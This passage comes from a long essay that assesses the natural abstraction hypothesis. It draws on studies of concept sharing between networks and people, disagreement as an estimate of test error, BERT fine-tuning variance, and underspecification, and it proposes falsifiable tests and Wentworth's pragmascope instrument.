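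The evidence that people can learn the network's concepts is narrow. It comes from four exceptional players, and Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that correspond to sparse linear directions in the network's activity. The search would have missed a more complicated concept, which might also be harder to teach. Nobody tested whether AlphaZero could learn concepts from people, and it is not a general-purpose learner, so we can't infer that it could learn a human concept unrelated to winning, such as that of an elegant game.

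Chess is also a favourable case for finding shared concepts, because people and AlphaZero have the same board, pieces and rules, and nearly the same goal. Even so, Schut and colleagues attribute part of the difference between them to motivation, since AlphaZero's training rewards an accurate evaluation of the current position.

### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that learners share concepts almost entirely because the learners are alike. He asks what would count as evidence against the hypothesis, and discusses four kinds of difference between learners that its defenders might use to explain away cases where concepts aren't shared.

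- **Senses.** A system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", and one with a black-and-white camera may not.
- **Surroundings.** Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one.
- **Constraints.** A system with unlimited memory can store the right action for every situation and has no need to summarise anything. A tarantula lacks the brain for a concept of Bulgaria, however many lectures it attends.
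- **Goals.** Honeybees respond to a dance that indicates where flowers are, which people took years of study to understand.

Harwood illustrates the last two with a game on a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white at random. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the pixel beneath it. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With enough memory, it could have a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. If its program has to be short, it will need the categories "top half" and "bottom half". Another player scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. This player will need "rim" and "middle", although it has the same board, the same senses and the same limit on its program.

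If the hypothesis exempts all four kinds of difference, it reduces to the claim that similar systems in similar circumstances form similar concepts. Harwood calls the extreme version, that identical systems have the same abstractions, the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis.

In the comments on the essay, Wentworth fully accepts only one of the exemptions, that the systems have to share most of their environment. He expects different senses to matter less as systems become more capable, and points out that people use the concepts of infrared and radio waves even though they cannot see either. He rejects the exemption for different goals and constraints, saying that if these kept systems from converging, that would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. This applies only if the goals and constraints reward fairly general abilities and the systems actually acquire those abilities.

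Wentworth argues that a system has to use natural abstractions to reason both correctly and efficiently. Without them, it could still reason correctly, for example by simulating the world at the quantum level, but it would need exponentially more computing power or data. If it used abstractions that don't match the world, it would make mistakes. Weaker or narrower systems would use only some natural abstractions, but these would still come from the same discrete set.

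The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it appears. If independent coin tosses set the starting colours, no pixel carries information about any other. On Wentworth and Lorell's definition, the board then has no natural latent apart from a constant, so there is nothing for learners to converge on. The categories come from the scoring rules. Another reader of the essay makes a similar point, and adds that if both players used the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. Similarly, AI systems that deal with people have a reason to learn human concepts, whether or not those concepts are natural.

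But the game does show that a concept can be useful without being natural. A player that needs "top half" to score points has a concept that summarises its goal rather than its world. This is a problem for the claim that learners mostly draw their concepts from a shared set, unless such goal-specific concepts are rare in practice.

Wentworth's condition about general ability also makes the hypothesis hard to test. The vision networks that have been compared with people aren't general-purpose learners, so their differences from people don't refute his version, and their similarities give it only limited support. A fair test would need a measure of general ability that doesn't depend on whether a system uses the expected concepts.

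Harwood suggests two ways to make the claim more precise. One, which he credits to Alex Altair, is to show that small changes in a system's goals cause only small changes in its concepts, so that very different concepts would require extremely different goals. The other is to define the natural abstractions and then prove that any system that succeeds at its goals must use them. He knew of no work that had done either.

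### The argument from thermodynamics

A related objection from the philosophy of physics concerns Wentworth's example of a gas. In his view, after a short time only the gas's energy, volume and number of particles help to predict its motion. He regards this as a fact about the gas that holds for people, aliens and machines.

Critics reply that getting from particles to thermodynamics requires choices that facts about the particles do not determine. Entropy, for example, depends on how many microscopic arrangements look the same on a large scale. Because positions and velocities vary continuously, there are infinitely many arrangements, so physicists have to divide the possibilities into cells before counting them, and different cells give different entropies. The entropy of the exact probability distribution over arrangements never changes, so entropy's tendency to increase depends on using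 the coarser description.

This is right about entropy, but entropy isn't on Wentworth's list. The energy, volume and particle number of a gas stay the same however one divides up the microscopic possibilities. His example depends instead on the choice of which parts of the gas to compare and how long to wait. Someone who could track single molecules for a billionth of a second could use their positions, and someone who could tell two isotopes apart would want to know the proportion of each as well as the total number of particles.

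Another part of the objection is that no single microscopic property corresponds to temperature in every system. In an ordinary gas, temperature reflects the average energy of the moving molecules, but the radiation inside a hot oven also has a temperature and contains no molecules. This does not disqualify temperature as a natural abstraction, because Wentworth and Lorell require only that separate parts of a system each reveal the abstraction and that it account for what those parts have in common. Different microscopic ingredients can satisfy both conditions.

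The objection is stronger when applied to physics as a whole. Theories at different scales use different concepts, and often one theory does not turn smoothly into the other. For instance, ray optics predicts infinite brightness where light rays focus, while wave optics predicts fine fringes there that ray optics can't describe. A network trained only on quantum simulations might therefore form concepts with no everyday counterpart. Comparisons between people and networks hardly test this possibility, because they nearly always use objects that people can see and name.

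### Which versions survive

The strongest version of the hypothesis, that any capable learner will arrive at the concepts people use, does not fit the evidence. Image networks use predictive patterns that people cannot see, text models are weaker on sensory concepts, and AlphaZero found chess concepts that grandmasters had missed.

The evidence better supports a version of the hypothesis in which learners use overlapping subsets of a common stock of concepts. Networks share many recognisable concepts with people, and they share these more widely with each other than the concepts people can't interpret. In this version, differences in senses, data and goals would affect which concepts a learner uses. The chess study gives some support to the further claim that a general learner can acquire concepts it lacks. The least tested claim is that the stock is discrete, which Wentworth regards as the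 source of the hypothesis's real predictions. The studies of object similarity cannot test this claim, because their methods always produce separate dimensions, even if a network uses a continuous range.

A weaker version of the hypothesis is that the world permits good low-dimensional summaries, even if many systems never use them. Similarly, general relativity can be a correct account of gravity although most people get by without it. None of the differences between people and networks is evidence against this version, but it gives no reason to expect that a trained network will use the summaries.

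### Generalisation without human concepts

The explanation of why networks generalise can do without human concepts, because the bound depends only on how many functions training might produce.

Ilyas and colleagues found that a network can predict labels people supplied, such as "cat" and "dog", using features that no person would recognise, and still do well on new photographs from the same source. If networks trained on different samples choose from one limited set of such features, and combine them in limited ways, their effective hypothesis class is just as small as if they had used ears and whiskers.

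Allowing for non-human concepts raises the limit on the gap very little. In the earlier illustration with ten concepts from a stock of a million, adding another million that people never use would raise the limit only from about 9.15 to 9.18 percentage points.

For the natural abstraction hypothesis to explain why machine learning generalises, the networks that training could produce from one data source must share a set of concepts, but people need not share them. It would not weaken the explanation if networks trained on quantum simulations learned entirely different concepts from networks trained on holiday photographs.

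Human concepts matter more when the data change. Slightly altering a photograph can reverse the faint patterns while leaving the ears and whiskers intact, and the bound does not apply to the altered photographs because they come from a new source. Human concepts also matter for Wentworth's original purpose, because a network built from a small set of unfamiliar concepts could generalise very well and still be difficult for people to instruct or inspect.

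## Tests that tie shared concepts to generalisation

Experimenters usually measure how similar two networks are or how well they generalise, but rarely whether similarity and generalisation are related. Testing for a relationship requires a falsifiable claim about shared concepts, and "most learners use the same abstractions" is too vague to be falsified.

### What would count against the hypothesis

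Harwood ran into this problem in the discussion under his essay. When he pointed out that many systems do not converge on the same abstractions, readers would agree that this was obvious, then move on to another part of the hypothesis without treating it as counter-evidence. He asked one of them what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if systems failing to converge did not.

The reader answered that the hypothesis is about systems that optimise for something, and that it would be evidence against the hypothesis if different AI systems did not converge in how they represent reality. But he also expected the hypothesis to hold under some restricted set of assumptions, and thought the real question was how restricted. On this view, a failure to converge would only narrow the assumptions under which the hypothesis holds.

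Another reader took the hypothesis to mean that natural abstractions exist, which needs only one good example, such as the counting numbers. In an essay, Harwood offers to design a system that lacks any abstraction someone names. Both could be right, since a concept can be common among learners without being universal. Testing an intermediate claim about "most" learners requires first deciding which learners to count, because a hundred near-copies of one image network would make almost any concept look universal.

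### A version that can fail

One testable version of the hypothesis can be checked with 40 networks, ten each of four designs: fully connected, convolutional, recurrent (which read their input step by step) and transformer. Each network starts from its own random weights and learns to label pictures of the same simulated world, using 50,000 pictures that no other network sees. Before training begins, the experimenter chooses a method for extracting concepts from a network. After training, the experimenter uses this method to score how closely each pair of networks' concepts match on new pictures, where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one. This version of the hypothesis fails if the average score for pairs with different designs is less than two thirds of the score from running the method twice on the same network.

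The comparison with a repeat analysis is necessary because the extraction method may be unreliable. For example, Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders sometimes shared only 30 per cent of their features when trained on the same network. Any threshold is partly arbitrary. In Mahner and colleagues' study of vision networks, the most widely shared dimensions reached about two thirds of the maximum their method could detect, but the median network averaged only about a quarter. Those networks had learned from different images for different tasks, so the results don't refute this version, but they suggest that it could easily fail.

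The list of distinct concepts must also stop growing as networks are added, because a high score alone would not show that the networks draw on a limited stock. Suppose each of 40 networks uses 50 concepts chosen at random from a stock of 100. The first ten networks would use nearly all of the stock, and the other 30 would add almost nothing to the list. If no two networks shared a concept, the list would reach 500 after ten networks and 2,000 after 40. We can also count the claim as failed if the last 20 networks lengthen the list by more than a tenth. This part of the test matters most for generalisation, because the bound for finite classes requires a stock that does not change with the training sample.

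A pass would show only that these four designs converge in this simulated world, and Wentworth could reply to a failure that small networks lack the general ability his claim requires. We would still learn something about generalisation from the test, because small networks generalise too.

### Four predictions

If networks generalise because they build their functions from a shared stock of natural abstractions, we should expect the following.

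- Networks that generalise better share more concepts, because a network that does badly has presumably learned something peculiar to its own sample.
- Labels that follow natural concepts need fewer examples than equally complex labels that do not.
- Removing redundancy from the data, so that each fact about a picture appears in only one place, reduces both the sharing of concepts and generalisation.
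- Independently trained networks agree even on inputs unlike their training data, as long as the same concepts still determine the answer.

Other explanations make some of the same predictions. Networks might be biased toward simple functions, or they might be similar to each other because they learned from the same examples. For each explanation, the table shows what we should expect if it alone were true.

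| Test | Natural abstractions | Simplicity bias | Shared training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do better networks share more? | Yes, even with separate samples | Yes, if the correct function is simple | Only if their examples overlap |
| Are natural labels easier than equally complex ones? | Yes | No | No |
| Does removing redundancy matter? | Sharing and generalisation both fall | Little, if the labels stay equally simple | Little, if the overlap stays the same |
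| Do networks agree on unfamiliar inputs? | Yes, and mostly on correct answers | Yes, but also on wrong answers from simple shortcuts | Only on inputs close to the shared examples |

The tests of labels and redundancy distinguish natural abstractions from both rivals. Most of the relevant experiments, however, measure how often networks agree.

### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

More accurate networks are bound to agree more in their outputs. Wherever two networks give different answers, at least one is wrong, so two networks that each have an error rate of *e* can disagree on at most 2*e* of inputs. If the error rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent, the maximum disagreement falls from 40 to 10 per cent. A test of the prediction therefore has to compare the concepts inside the networks. The evidence from such comparisons is mixed. Huh and colleagues found that more capable networks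 agreed more on which inputs were near neighbours, while Mahner and colleagues found almost no relation between shared dimensions and accuracy.

The networks must also differ in how well they really generalise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small language task. For the smaller model, the test-set error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error was only 0.21. About 93 per cent of the variance therefore came from the choice of test examples, so ranking these runs by test accuracy would mostly reflect noise. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences in generalisation.

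In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported that two networks trained on separate samples disagree on about as many new inputs as either one gets wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that this remains roughly true when both networks learn from the same examples. The researchers trained sets of 100 ResNet-18s, a common type of image network, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives average percentages.

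| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training examples only | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5 | 30.2 |

One can therefore estimate such a network's error without labelled test data by training a second network and counting how often the two disagree.

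Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two networks disagree equals their test error, on average, if the networks are well calibrated as a group. For example, of the photographs that 70 per cent of the networks call a cat, 70 per cent must really show cats. Suppose there are only two labels, and a fraction *q* of the networks answer "cat" on a certain set of inputs. Two networks picked at random disagree on such an input with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Calibration means that a fraction *q* of these inputs really are cats. A random network gets those wrong with probability 1 − *q* and the rest wrong with probability *q*, so its expected error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, which is also 2*q*(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.7, both are 42 per cent.

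The proof makes no assumption about the networks' concepts. Imagine networks that are always right about easy photographs and guess at random among ten labels for hard ones. On the hard photographs, each has an error of 90 per cent and each pair disagrees 90 per cent of the time, so the equality holds although the networks share nothing that helps with those photographs. (Real networks don't fit this picture exactly, because on some photographs they disagree more than they err, and on others less.)

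*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) simplifies the proof and shows that it requires only one network that gives probabilities for its answers. "Disagreement" then means how often two answers drawn from those probabilities differ. The equality therefore follows from calibration, so it can't be evidence that separately trained networks have converged.

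Kirsch and Gal also question how useful the theorem is. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on more CIFAR-10 photographs and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Calibration was worse on the inputs where the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Checking whether the theorem applies to new data means checking calibration, which requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. But error still rose almost linearly with disagreement in these experiments, so the pattern is more robust than the explanation for it.

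### A hundred copies of BERT

Agreement on unfamiliar inputs is a harder test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies started with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

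On new sentence pairs from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same answer for 93.1 per cent of the sentence pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other made from its words. For example, "the engineer saw the inspector" doesn't imply "the inspector saw the engineer", but a model that uses the shortcut will predict that it does. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three types of sentence for which the shortcut fails. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

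| Change that misleads the shortcut | Worst copy | Best copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping subject and object | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Adding a phrase such as "near the inspector" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Turning a passive sentence into an active one | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The copies behaved almost identically on familiar data but varied widely on sentence pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. The worst and best copies gave different answers to about two thirds of those pairs. Even if the distinction between subject and object is a natural abstraction for language, most copies did not use it reliably, although they had learned from the same data and shared nearly all their starting weights. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training has many equally attractive solutions, so small accidents decide which one a network reaches. They contrast this with people, who arrive at similar rules of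 grammar although they hear very different sentences as children.

The training task was probably too narrow to require grammar, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue, since the shortcut works well on ordinary sentence pairs. But this means that a network can generalise well to familiar data without using the relevant abstraction.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites some evidence about how the copies differed internally. In 2022, Juneja and colleagues divided the 100 copies into those that did relatively well on these sentences and those that failed badly. The two groups lay in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. The more successful copies used grammatical features, while the others treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

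This partly supports the prediction that better networks share more, since the copies that generalised better to new types of sentence ended training in the same region. But the copies that failed also shared a region, so networks can evidently converge on a poor strategy as easily as on a good one. Sharing a region also does not establish that networks have the same individual concepts.

### Underspecification

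In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues report the same problem in image recognition, medicine and other areas. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The procedure then has no basis for selecting the model that will also work elsewhere.

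They distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward the wrong feature. Dermatologists, for example, sometimes mark suspicious patches of skin with ink, and a network can learn to rely on the ink. Every network trained on such photographs should tend to make the same mistake, whereas identically trained networks fail in different ways if the procedure is underspecified.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

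In a medical example, ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

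These results count against the prediction that independently trained networks agree on unfamiliar inputs. They count less against the explanation of generalisation, because the bound for small classes only covers new data from the same source as the training data. Networks that differ only on pixelated photographs could all have the same simple surrogate on ordinary ones. The BERT and ImageNet experiments are several years old, and larger models trained on more varied data might agree more. Runs of BiT, a larger image network first trained on about 300 million images, disagreed less than runs of ResNet-50, though accuracy on damaged photographs still depended on the seed.

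### Agreement on wrong answers

High agreement can also be misleading, because networks can agree by making the same mistakes. Suppose two networks have an average error of *e* and disagree on a fraction *d* of inputs. They give the same answer to a fraction 1 − *d*, and both can be right on at most 1 − *e*. They must therefore give the same wrong answer to at least

(1 − *d*) − (1 − *e*) = *e* − *d*

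of all inputs. The table applies this to the published figures. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. All the figures are percentages.

| Networks and test data | Error | Disagreement | Same wrong answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, familiar sentence pairs | about 16 | 6.9 | about 9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1 | 16.0 | 8.1 |
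| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1 | 50.9 | 23.2 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0 | 25.3 | 22.7 |

In all five cases, disagreement underestimates the error by about a third or more, so the near equality that Jiang and colleagues found does not hold for these networks. Even where it does hold, the two networks share many mistakes. With two labels, both networks are wrong on exactly *e* − *d*/2 of inputs. If *e* and *d* are both 10 per cent, that is 5 per cent of inputs, compared with 1 per cent if the networks made their mistakes independently.

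Networks can share mistakes for several reasons. If an input is mislabelled, networks that understand it correctly will all appear to make the same mistake. All 100 copies of BERT got the same 526 of the 9,815 familiar sentence pairs wrong, and McCoy and colleagues point out that some of those pairs are arguably mislabelled. Other pairs required counting or general knowledge that the copies apparently lacked. Networks may also share mistakes because they started from the same weights, as the copies of BERT and the BiT networks did. The ResNet-50s did not, but they had the same design and training data.

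Networks can also share a shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues turned passive sentences into active ones, the average copy was right only 1 per cent of the time, so pairs of copies disagreed, on average, on at most about 2 per cent of these sentences. An error estimate based on disagreement would therefore be about 2 per cent or less, when the actual error was 99 per cent.

Shared mistakes do not always count against natural abstractions. Two networks might both call a wolf a dog because they have the same reasonable concept of a dog, or because they both rely on the background. Counting agreements can't distinguish these causes, but an experimenter could separate them by changing the input, for example by altering the background while leaving the animal alone. If both networks then changed their answers, they were probably relying on the background.

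### Changing the labels and the redundancy

A fair test of natural labels must compare them with other labels that are equally complex. Zhang and colleagues' random labels are unsuitable because they are as complex as labels can be, so a simplicity bias would also make them harder to learn. Ilyas and colleagues' altered photographs are a better comparison. They show that networks can learn from labels that follow patterns people don't notice, but not whether this takes more examples than learning from visible features.

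The experimenter also has to decide how to measure a rule's complexity. Counting the natural concepts in a rule makes rules based on natural concepts simpler by definition, so the prediction becomes trivially true. If the experimenter counts the pixels a rule uses instead, a natural concept may be far more complex than an arbitrary rule.

In an artificial example, each picture has 100 pixels and an overall shade, which is light or dark with equal probability. Each pixel independently matches the shade 90 per cent of the time. The shade is highly redundant, since many different groups of pixels reveal it. One rule labels the pictures by overall shade, and another labels them by the colour of pixel 37. The second rule is simpler in the sense that it depends on only one input.

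Suppose a linear classifier learns like Nagarajan and Kolter's, by adding up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 for light and −1 for dark). After one example, it can recognise the shade of nearly every new picture. If we instead label the pictures by pixel 37, the other 99 pixels outweigh that pixel, so the classifier still responds to the overall shade and is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, however many examples it gets. A learner that tried each single-pixel rule in turn could find the right one with about 40 examples.

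We can also remove the redundancy by making pixel 37 always match the shade and setting every other pixel by coin toss. The picture still reveals the shade, but only through that pixel. The table compares linear classifiers that each learned the shade from ten examples. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the weights of two classifiers trained on separate samples.

| Where the shade appears | Error on new pictures | Similarity of the two classifiers |
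|---|---|---|
| In all 100 pixels, with some noise | almost 0 | about 0.95 |
| Only in pixel 37 | about 37 per cent | about 0.09 |

Both generalisation and convergence fall, as the natural abstraction explanation predicts. Without redundancy, the classifier needs about 270 examples to reach 5 per cent error. A learner that searched the single-pixel rules directly would need only about 11, so the effect depends heavily on how the learner works. Experiments would be needed to establish whether deep networks behave more like the linear classifier or the direct search.

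Existing results are mixed. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the trained skull network did not use the fact that each half of the picture nearly determines the other. Wentworth's informal trial with image-generating networks was more encouraging. In a discussion under *The Pragmascope Idea*, he reports that separate patches of a generated image depended strongly on the same few internal directions and were otherwise roughly independent, as expected if the network had learned the information that the patches share. But he didn't remove the redundancy to see whether generalisation got worse.

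### An instrument for finding concepts

All four tests would be easier with a reliable way to list a network's concepts. In *The Pragmascope Idea*, Wentworth proposes an instrument for this, probably a computer program. It would take a trained network, and perhaps the data or simulator the network learned from, and output the natural summaries that the network uses.

Wentworth compares the pragmascope to a thermometer. A thermometer is useful because when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools and the other warms, almost whatever they are made of. The pragmascope would depend on a similar regularity, that many kinds of learner use subsets of the same summaries. If they don't, it has nothing consistent to measure.

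If the idea works, he expects two things beyond the hypothesis's claims about convergence and human concepts. First, two systems with the same summaries should be able to predict the same things on new data. Second, a system should predict accurately about the concepts that the instrument finds in it, and inaccurately about those it does not find. These are the closest to a direct test of whether shared concepts explain generalisation, because an experimenter could use a list of a network's concepts to forecast where it will succeed and fail.

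Wentworth had not decided what form the output should take. As a first step, he proposed skipping the list and translating between two networks with different architectures, using the small changes to training images that he tried on MNIST.

One commenter objected that any two networks with a perfect fit to the training data would look alike in this experiment, even if their concepts differed, because the comparison depends only on their outputs. The commenter suggested using networks that still make errors, so that their outputs differ and any remaining similarity is stronger evidence of shared concepts.

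Another commenter gave a reason why the translation might fail even between networks with the same concepts. If every training picture has a white background, a network can use any combination of the background pixels as a constant. The data doesn't favour any particular combination, so two networks will probably use different ones. The networks would then give the same outputs on the training pictures but different outputs if someone changed the background, which is a small-scale case of underspecification.

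Wentworth's trial with image generators also compared outputs rather than concepts. He found that when two networks produced nearly the same image, roughly the same small changes to it were possible in both.

Researchers can check whether an instrument detects more than outputs by trying it on networks whose differences are already known. If it finds the same concepts in both of Kumar and colleagues' skull networks, for example, it is only measuring their outputs. Researchers can also work out which frequencies each network trained on modular addition uses and compare them with the instrument's list. Another commenter suggested starting with small artificial tasks like these and including very different learners, such as decision trees and programs that learn explicit logical rules. If an instrument could find the same concept in several of these learners, similar architecture would be a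 much less likely explanation for the match.
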